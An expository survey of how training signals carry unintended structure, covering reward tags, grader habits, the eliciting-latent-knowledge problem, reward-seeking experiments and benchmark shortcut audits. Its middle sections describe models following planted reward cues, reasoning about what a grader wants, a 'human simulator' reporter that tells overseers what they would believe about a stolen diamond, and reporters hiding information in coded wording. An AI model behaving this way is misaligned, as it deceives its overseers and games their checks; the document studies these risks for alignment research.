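# What language models learn from the structure of supervision

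## What a training signal carries besides the right answer

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers shape its behaviour with a training signal, which can consist of example answers to copy, preferences between pairs of answers, or scores. The signal is meant to mark the outputs developers want, but it also contains patterns they did not intend the model to learn, such as the usual length of a preferred answer or the subjects on which the example answers are refusals. A model can learn these patterns and still answer every training question correctly, so developers may not notice until a pattern no longer holds.

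Take one training item, which Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, use to illustrate their experiments. The question is "What is 2+2?" and the options are 3, 4 and 5. The tag "(Reward: 5)" stands beside the 4, "(Reward: 0)" stands beside each of the others, and the target answer is B, the letter of the 4. A model can reach B by adding two and two. It can also reach B by picking whichever option has the highest number printed next to it, with no arithmetic at all. Both routes end in the same letter and earn the same credit. If the tag marks the correct option in every item of the dataset, nothing in the dataset favours one route over the other, even though every label is right. (The models that Jia and Wu trained on such items did go on to follow the tag when the experimenters moved it to a wrong option.)

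### How training uses the signal

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example answers and adjust the model's weights, its learned numerical parameters, to make those answers more probable. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens (words or parts of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the quantity −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁). Every token of the answer has equal weight in this sum, whether it is part of a bullet point, an opening apology or the digit that solves the problem. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accordingly describes SFT as the stage that teaches formatting and the basic habit of answering questions.

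Preference training uses comparisons between answers. Its most common simple form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers typically apply after SFT, as *WildTrace* (2026) notes. Each training item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Let Δ be the logarithm of an answer's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under a frozen reference copy. DPO lowers −log σ(β(Δ_chosen − Δ_rejected)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. This raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The pair doesn't record why the chosen answer was preferred, so the model can learn anything that regularly differs between chosen and rejected answers.

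In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of learning from examples, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many of the experiments use a version called GRPO, in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same prompt. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts score 1 and six score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Lambert explains that every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. In a successful attempt, a correct number, a lucky mistake on the way to it and a cheerful closing line therefore all become more likely. If all eight attempts score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

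The grader can be a person, a program that compares a final number with an answer key, a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences), or a judge (a language model instructed to grade). *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) is a typical example of training with judges. It used GRPO on about 117,000 user instructions, with eight attempts at each, and the judges gave scores from 0 to 9. Such instructions have no answer key, so the judge's score is the only signal.

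*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a technique that recurs in this research because it reduces the computing resources each experiment needs. It freezes the model's original weights and trains small added matrices instead. For a frozen matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a rank-16 adapter consists of two thin matrices with about 131,000 numbers in total, 128 times fewer than the original. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. An experimenter can therefore train dozens of adapters on the same model, each on a slightly different version of the data, and compare them.

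### Content, structure and four channels

The content of supervision is what a label, demonstration or reward conveys about the task, such as which answer is correct. The structure of supervision is everything else about the signal that varies in a regular way. A cue is a feature of the input or format that predicts the rewarded answer without being part of the task, such as "(Reward: 5)". Whether a feature counts as content or structure depends on the task. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The initial letters are content in that task, although they would be incidental to the style of most poems.

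Structure reaches the model through four channels, of which answer format is the most visible. Lambert compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no post-training, names George W. Bush and then continues with what looks like stray web-page text. The post-trained Tülu 3 405B names him and stops after two tidy sentences. The base model could already give the right name, and post-training changed the format of the answer.

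A model can also learn from which questions are refused in its training data. Suppose a company writes refusals for every training question that names a prescription drug and ordinary answers for all the rest. Each refusal may be sensible on its own, but from the pattern across them a model might learn to decline anything that sounds medical, or to treat its own knowledge of drugs as unreliable.

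Grader habits are the tastes of the people or models that score answers. Lambert lists several that pass easily from preference data into the finished model: a preference for long answers, certain formatting and flattery, and undue weight on an answer's opening words. The grading prompt of MT-Bench, an early and influential test of chat models, instructs the judge to ignore the length and order of the answers and the names of the assistants. This instruction suggests that judges would not ignore these things unprompted.

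The remaining channel is the pattern of reward, meaning which parts of an answer earn or lose points and which parts nobody checks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, learned to reason through RL. Türkoğlu (2026) reports in *Large Language Models* that its rule-based rewards checked the final answer and the output format. An error in the working therefore did not lower the reward if the final answer was right.

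### Two older cases

This problem predates chat models. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained image classifiers on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave 0.861.

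A classifier trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same pool. It scored only 0.805 and 0.733 within the individual hospitals, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, and 0.815 on images from a third system in Indiana. To test whether the hospital was the reason, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the classifier scored about the same on the pool (0.739) as in Indiana (0.732). When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

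The networks scored 0.733 and 0.805 within one hospital, well above chance, so they had probably learned something about lungs too, although differences between a hospital's own departments may explain part of those scores. It is therefore a little too strong to say, as people often do, that the classifier learned the hospital instead of the disease. The pattern recurred in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, where classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on images from another hospital system.

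*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the other case, a video-game agent rewarded for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Running right and seeking the coin had earned identical rewards throughout training, and running right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

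A success rate alone would have hidden this. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline policy that just cycled through rightward moves and jumps collected it in 55.5%, because the coin often lay in its path.

### Shortcuts, facts and beliefs about the evaluator

Both older cases are shortcuts, rules that tie a surface feature directly to the rewarded output. A language model could learn more than that from the same regularity, because it has already been trained on a great deal of text about datasets, exams and graders. In the tagged sum, a model that picks B because of the tag might have learned to choose the option beside the biggest number. It might instead have learned something about the data, that scores printed in these questions are accurate, or something about the evaluator, that whoever grades these answers wants the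 high-scoring option, correct or not.

Different tests can distinguish these possibilities. A shortcut tied to the exact tag should disappear when an experimenter replaces the tag with a star rating, whereas a general fact about printed scores should carry over. If the model has learned a belief about the evaluator, its behaviour should change when it learns that the grader has changed, even if the question stays the same. In practice the distinctions are less clear, and Jia and Wu caution that cue-dependent outputs alone do not show an internalised goal.

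Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example of a belief about an evaluator in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They asked a model from late in an RL run for a random odd number, but seemingly stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should give an even number, and answered 4. They call it reward-seeking when a model conditions its behavior on a grader's supposed preferences. They distinguish this from reward hacking, which is getting a high score by unintended means, because a model can skip difficult software tests out of narrow habit without reasoning about a grader.

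### Encoded, used, believed

Claims about what a model has learned also differ in strength. The weakest is that the model encodes the information, meaning that someone can read it off the model's internal activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict the property in question from those activations alone. A probe can score well by memorising individual words, so researchers run control tasks with random labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts.

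Even a sound probe result does not show whether the model uses the information. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises a method that Elazar and colleagues used in 2021 to test this. They deleted the directions that encoded a property from the activations, measured how the model's output changed, and compared that change with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

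To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change the input or the activations and see the behaviour change. In the X-ray study, a separate network trained to name the hospital was right on 99.95% of NIH images, which shows only that the images contain enough information to identify the hospital. Altering the disease rates showed that the pneumonia classifiers exploited that information. By contrast, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the coin agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. This may not be true of such agents in general, since the one that Langosco and colleagues trained missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one.

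The strongest claim is that a model has beliefs. "Belief" here describes how a representation functions and implies nothing about consciousness. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements, each a matter of degree. The representation should be accurate, be coherent (it should not represent both a claim and its negation as true), work uniformly across subjects, and be used by the model in producing its output.

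*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) turned similar ideas into tests. The researchers implanted false claims in models, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F. They then checked whether each claim affected loosely related work, such as code for a smart oven, whether it survived argument, and whether the model represented it internally as it represents true statements. A persuasive prompt made a model use the claim, but the model dropped it under pressure, so a model may use a claim without believing it. Synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on tens of thousands of invented articles that take the claim for granted, often passed all three tests. It did worse with absurd claims. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied that law to physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so it is unclear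 whether the model believed it.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Few studies support all of these claims at once, and the method largely fixes which ones are within reach.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | That correct labels fit several rules equally well, under stated assumptions | Which rule a real model learns |
| Dataset audit | That a cue exists and how well it predicts the answer | Whether any model uses it |
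| Fine-tuning experiment | That a planted regularity causes a behaviour, with the rest of the data held fixed | How common such regularities are in commercial training |
| Reward experiment | That a particular grader or pattern of checking shifts behaviour | How much was new learning and how much the model's existing habits |
| Observation of released models | That a behaviour occurs in systems people use | Its cause, since outsiders rarely see the training data |
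| Belief-change experiment | That behaviour depends on what the model takes the grader to want | Whether beliefs acquired in ordinary training work the same way |
| Trial of a remedy | That a change in training reduces the measured behaviour | Whether the learned rule is gone or only dormant |

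## Theory of why correct labels leave the learned rule open

A model can answer the tagged sum either by adding or by reading the tag. This is a small case of underdetermination, where the same evidence fits more than one hypothesis. For a model in training, the hypotheses are rules that turn inputs into outputs. Suppose rules A and B give the same outputs with the same probabilities on every training item. The loss, which training lowers, is a sum over those items, so it is the same for both rules. Extra items help distinguish the rules only if A and B disagree on some of them.

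Bayes' rule shows what is left to decide the matter:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

If both rules fit equally well, the last factor is 1 and the odds after training equal the odds before it. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss by many small changes to the weights, is not literally Bayesian, but something has to take the place of the prior odds. The candidates are what the model has already learned and how easily training can reach each rule from there.

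How easy a rule is to learn matters because learning slows down as the loss falls. With the standard loss, the error signal on an item is 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the target answer. A model that gives two options 50% each has an error signal of 0.5. Once it has learned to read the tag and gives the target 99%, the signal is 0.01, so the error signal available for learning addition as well is fifty times smaller.

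Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how much a model's earlier training affects what it learns from later examples. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses which of five ships to send on a trade route. They first trained one copy of the model GLM-4.5-Air on documents about dispatchers who obey a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and profit always called for the same choice of ship. On new cases where the two conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. Anthropic found the same pattern in a toy experiment that trained two models on identical cheese preferences. One came to favour affordable things in general and the other American things,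 depending on the documents each had seen earlier.

The starting point determined which rule the model learned only while both rules fit the examples equally well. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, charter-following in the first copy fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the second fell from 92% to 46%. In ordinary conversation the first copy still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its motives would not have revealed the change.

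### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined a case in which one rule is honest and the other imitates human judgement. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its core is a predictor, a network that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose videos look good. Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and some might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The resulting video would look perfect. But the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict that video correctly.

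The obvious remedy is to add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, and train the reporter to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can only train it on situations simple enough for people to label with confidence, and they hope that its answers stay honest in harder ones.

Two reporters would do equally well in that training. The direct translator reads the predictor's internal state and converts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator reads only the actions and the predicted video, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

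| Situation | Labeller's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief visibly takes it | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and the video looks normal | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

If the training data contains only situations like the first two, both reporters have the same loss. The third kind arises later, when the system evaluates plans that people cannot follow. The simulator then gives the answer the person would have given, which is the answer the person wanted to check. The translator has learned the content of the labels, while the simulator has learned the labellers' habits of inference, which are part of the structure of the supervision.

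### What label errors do

So far the labels have been perfect. Now suppose labellers get 300 of 10,000 items wrong, always because a theft looked harmless on camera. A perfect translator disagrees with the labels on those 300 items and scores 97%, while a perfect simulator reproduces the labellers' mistakes and scores 100%, so the simulator has the lower loss.

The translator minimises its loss by giving 97% probability to the answer it reads off the predictor. Its loss then averages −(0.97 ln 0.97 + 0.03 ln 0.03), or about 0.135 nats per item, which totals about 1,347 nats (1,944 bits) over 10,000 items. The simulator's loss is zero, so the translator would need prior odds of about 2^1,944 to one in its favour to make up the difference. With a single error in 10,000 items, the gap shrinks to about 15 bits, or odds of roughly 27,000 to one, which a strong prior might plausibly supply.

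This calculation assumes that the errors are systematic. If labellers occasionally press the wrong key, a simulator can't predict when, so it has no advantage over the translator.

Christiano and colleagues similarly estimate that if 10,000 items are enough to train an honest reporter, developers can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong, and rechecking the few items with an outsized influence on the reporter. They regard errors as the easier half of the problem, because a developer with flawless labels would still face the tie.

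### Simplicity bias

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit simple functions before complicated ones. This simplicity bias is one reason for optimism about which rule a network will learn when several fit the labels equally well. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that it could even correct labelling errors. A pretrained model may already have a compact way to represent the right answer. "Give the right answer" would then be a simpler rule than "give the right answer except where a labeller would be fooled", and the model might learn the simpler rule and leave the errors unfitted.

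A 2023 study by Burns and colleagues, which Harris and colleagues cite, provides some evidence for this. Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels written by weaker ones and found that the strong models outperformed their weaker teachers. The strong models recovered more of the right answers when they were first trained, without labels, on material related to the task. This is what we would expect if the bias works better when the intended concept is already prominent in the model.

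But the students avoided only some of their teachers' errors. Harris and colleagues point out that a bad rule can also be simple. "Agree with the user" is a very short rule, and it explains many labels if raters like agreement. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises recent theoretical work in which students likewise inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the arrangement of the data makes correction possible.

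It is unclear how strong simplicity bias is in large language models, and whether the translator or the simulator is the simpler rule. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the second uncertainty with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. In their example, a predictor tracks every cell, while humans see only counts of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or collide. The translator needs a dictionary that gives the exact pattern of cells for each object, and the dictionary's length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the objects. The simulator needs only the humans' rough rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly. The translator may therefore be simpler when the objects are small, but the simulator is simpler when they are large enough.

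A language model also starts with much knowledge about what people say and believe, because it learned from their writing. A simulator could reuse that knowledge with little added complexity. Christiano and colleagues discuss this possibility but do not rely on it, since they think a reporter could learn to model people without such reuse. Researchers can measure the complexity of the toy functions on which they demonstrate simplicity bias, but they have no comparable measure for "report what you represent as true" inside a language model.

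### Two proposed remedies

If the bias can't be trusted, developers could change the training objective so that the two reporters no longer tie. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to do this and received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sort most of them by the counterexamples that defeat them. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge.)

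One family of proposals starts from a pair of worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. A simulator must give the same answer in both, whereas a translator gives different answers. So perhaps training should reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed. It works out which worlds a person would consider compatible with the footage, picks one at random and describes it. Its answers change with the internal state, but they don't depend on whether the diamond is safe.

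A better version rewards answers that are useful to a second AI, which might have to use them to guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers would be of little use for this. But the reporter could pass information in code, through its wording or its answers to questions that people cannot check. Rules against odd wording and inconsistent answers make this harder. To show how a reporter could still get around those rules, the Alignment Research Center had to assume that it could hide an efficient code in details that the footage leaves open, such as events on the far side of the moon. The Center considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to the proposals that made it necessary.

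The other remedy is to describe the evaluator to the model. Developers would collect labels from increasingly careful judges, tag each label with the quality of its judge, and then ask the model to answer as a better judge than any in the data would. The counterexample is a model that learns how labels depend on the tag. Given a tag that no real judge had, it may simulate a somewhat better judge who can still be fooled, or it may behave unpredictably.

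Harris and colleagues tried a small version of this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge whether a user's answers to one-digit sums were right, with a reward that also gave credit for agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the prompt described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a setting absent from training, the model wrongly agreed in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The result varied a lot between runs, and three of the nine kept the original model's tendency to agree. The experiment also can't settle the theoretical question, because a strict evaluator's verdict on one-digit sums always matches the truth. A model that simulated a strict evaluator would therefore score as well as one that reported its own assessment of the answer.

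These counterexamples come from a deliberately pessimistic method, in which Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one coherent situation where it fails, however unlikely. They found it plausible that ordinary training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter in practice, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The failed proposals show that nobody had a method guaranteed to produce an honest reporter, which is weaker than showing that models will become simulators.

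### Does reward select or reinforce?

The argument so far applies to both supervised training and RL. For RL, researchers also disagree about what a reward does to the model.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argued against a common expectation that very capable RL systems would want reward for its own sake. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and the model need not have reward as a goal or even represent it. By his test, a true reward optimiser would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza without getting the reward. He later limited the claim to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust the model directly towards higher-scoring outputs. GRPO belongs to the same family. The scope of the claim is still disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer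 Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms.

The selection view, developed in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, focuses instead on which patterns of computation would survive training. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Several very different motives can produce the same behaviour in training and so do equally well. A model might pursue reward, pursue a distant goal and seek reward because being deployed serves that goal, or have a patchwork of narrow habits that add up to a high score. The essay therefore turns to priors, including simplicity, speed of reasoning and what the model absorbed in pretraining. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural candidate because it is a simple goal that needs no extra steps of reasoning.

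The two views describe the same algorithm but differ in emphasis, as a calculation shows. Take a harder version of the tagged sum, in which doing the arithmetic succeeds 60% of the time and reading the tag always succeeds. Suppose a model reads the tag in 10% of its attempts and does the arithmetic in the rest. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. Attempts that use the tag therefore score 0.36 above the average, and attempts that use arithmetic score, on average, 0.04 below it. Repeated updates make tag-reading more common, as the selection view predicts.

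On the reinforcement view, however, training can't strengthen tag-reading if the model never does it, no matter how useful the tag is. Training can strengthen tag-reading that is merely rare. If the model reads the tag once in a thousand attempts, about 0.8% of groups of eight will contain such an attempt, or about 80 groups in 10,000 prompts. But if arithmetic and tag-reading both succeed every time, all attempts score the same and training doesn't change how often the model uses each method.

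The selection view implies that a model given enough varied training will tend to exploit any regularity in side information that raises its score. It also suggests that a general habit of working out what the grader rewards could replace many narrow tricks, because the habit still works in new environments where the model has no trick to use. If developers use only a few kinds of grader, a set of narrow tricks may be enough.

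On the reinforcement view, what a model learns depends mainly on what it was already doing when the reward arrived. It would learn to use a grader's quirks only if its attempts happened to trigger them, and the resulting habit might persist after the grader changed. Even rewards assigned at random, which carry no information about correctness, might strengthen existing habits. The view also allows for reward-seeking, because thoughts about graders can occur in a language model's early attempts and be reinforced like any others.

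The disagreement is partly about how thoroughly training finds the behaviors that earn reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* accepts that many current models probably finish RL without learning some forms of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. Its follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the selection model leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own motives.

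### Which rule a real model learns

Theory can show which rules fit a dataset and what would favor one over another, but it can't yet give the prior odds of each rule for a particular model. Those odds can change with details that seem incidental. For example, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize* reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after a model had gone through reasoning training.

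The dispatcher experiments show how much can depend on the training method alone. Baines and colleagues gave a different model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the charter documents and then trained it on cases where the charter and profit agreed. With supervised fine-tuning, the documents produced a 34% uplift in charter-following. With RL and no written reasoning, the difference from a control model was only 8%, and both models came to favour profit. When the researchers let the model reason in writing, it often used the charter to narrow down its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the profitable ship anyway. The model had learned the charter, and the training cases had never penalised following it, but its final choice followed a different rule. The researchers could see this only by testing cases where the two rules disagreed.

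## Dataset audits and planted-cue experiments on answer formats and visible scores

A partial-input test hides the part of each item that the task depends on and measures how often a model still answers correctly. If the model beats chance, the remaining text must contain some clue to the answer. The test examines the data rather than a finished model, so researchers can run it before anyone trains on that data.

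### Clues in crowd workers' sentences

The method became well known through natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true, might be true or must be false. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier to label items from the hypothesis alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the same baseline.

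The clues came from the workers' habits. A quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so words such as "nobody" and "never" predicted contradiction. Workers often made a hypothesis uncertain by adding a purpose or a reason, and made one true by replacing a specific word with a general one. The instructions may have encouraged this. In their example, the premise described two dogs running through a field, and the true hypothesis mentioned animals outdoors. "Outdoors" and "animal" were among the five words most strongly associated with true hypotheses in SNLI.

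These patterns, which Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artifacts, inflate test scores without making any label wrong. One of the best models of the time scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Since 72.7% is still far above chance, that model had learned more than the artifacts.

Deleting the easy items may not solve the problem. If developers remove every contradiction that contains the word "no", the word then predicts that a hypothesis is not a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing such words across the labels.

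*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the same test to ten datasets and recommended that future dataset reports include it. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that artifacts remain when language models replace the crowd workers, since classifiers that saw only hypotheses also did well on the model-written data. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on human ones, which suggests that the models share some patterns in their writing.

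### Multiple choice without the question

Modern chat models can take a partial-input test without extra training. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models the answer choices from multiple-choice benchmarks without the questions. Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples in the same format. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models significantly beat a baseline that always picks the most common letter. The largest gain, 33 percentage points, came from LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. People wrote HellaSwag's correct continuations and a model generated the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answers.

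Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations. To check for memorised answers, they replaced all four choices with copies of the right one, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do well. Scores rose above the baseline only once, and only slightly. They then showed the models one choice at a time. Scores on school science and general exam questions were lower than when all four choices were shown together, so the models were probably comparing the choices.

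The remaining explanation was that the models inferred the missing question. The researchers prompted LLaMA-2 to write a question that fitted the choices and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which the generated question was answerable and the answer was correct. In 42% of them, the generated question meant the same as the original. Reconstructing a question takes some knowledge of the subject, so it's hard to call it a shortcut in the way that looking for "nobody" is.

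Newer models appear to do this more often. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models and read samples of the reasoning they wrote before answering. Given only the choices, GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of the school science questions in ARC. When a model's reasoning on ARC included a guess at the question, the guess matched the original 83% of the time if the model's answer was right and 9% of the time if it was wrong.

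Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence, but it did reveal some crude strategies. One item asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, a model picked the engine because it was the only option that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the item wrong.

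*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to audit datasets. It reports a shortcut only if models can answer an item from its choices alone and the question they infer differs from the real one. Suppose a question about recycling has the choices styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that picks the can because it is the only drink has used a shortcut, but a model that infers a question about recycling has not. The best automated judge agreed with a human annotator on 82% of items, so the tool's counts are approximate.

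### What training could extract

A prompted model may miss patterns that it would pick up in training. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose answers without seeing the questions. On new items from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each, it scored 41%, compared with 23% without fine-tuning and 10% by chance. The fine-tuned model scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per item.

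GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers selected to reduce such problems. Without seeing the question, prompted models did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model did better, scoring 93% compared with 87%. GoldenSwag would therefore have looked cleaner than HellaSwag in an audit that relied on prompting. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model does not necessarily use patterns in the answer choices when it can see the question.

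Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separated patterns in a dataset from knowledge that a model already has. They split a benchmark of questions about images or videos into five parts, trained a text-only model on four and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this for each part, then subtracted the model's score before training. Training added 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, whose questions come from templates. More than half of its counting questions have the answer 2. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, training lowered the score by 0.7 points. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without images, so it was probably relying on general knowledge.

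Brown and colleagues also fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions generated from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the apparent improvement in visual reasoning did not depend on the videos.

The same problem affects medical benchmarks. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average and often described images that did not exist. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark without the X-rays, outscored both the leading models and radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark.

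In *Mirage*, accuracy fell when the researchers told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so an audit that asks for guesses can underestimate how often models answer correctly without the image. Accuracy rose when the prompt named the benchmark. The models may have learned how particular datasets work, although Asadi and colleagues note that leaked test questions could have contributed.

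Careful design helps, but often leaves some clues. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark on brain scans, removes dataset names from the questions and balances the positions of the right answers. A model without the scans still scored 49.4%, compared with 39.5% for chance. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved only 2 of 85 visual puzzles without the images, but it solved no more with them at the same reasoning setting. This comparison therefore gives little evidence about shortcuts a model might find by reasoning for longer.

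### Sentence templates and subject domains

A cue can also be grammatical. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studied syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. If geography questions in the training data usually share a template, a model might treat that template as a sign that the answer is a country. In the paper's illustration, a model answers "France" both when asked where Paris is located and when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

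To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on about 21,600 examples built from Wikipedia facts, with a separate template for each kind of fact. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the facts when the test prompt used the template from training, but only 40% when it used a template from another subject. The smaller models had similar drops, from 93% to 42% and from 92% to 51%. Replacing key words with their opposites made little difference as long as the template stayed the same. Replacing them with random words of the same grammatical type cut accuracy to between 13% and 24%, so a familiar template was not enough.

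It's less clear that the models made a mistake. The researchers deliberately used vague wording, in which one thing has a "fundamental association" with another, so that the words would not give away the subject. This left the template as one of the few signs of which fact was wanted, since the correct answer to a prompt naming a person could be an occupation, a religion or a native language. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can tie a sentence pattern to a subject, but in this dataset the pattern was arguably part of the task.

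Shaib and colleagues also tested released models on a public instruction-tuning collection. On sentiment classification with some words replaced by synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on templates they classed as familiar and 48% on the others. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on this collection.

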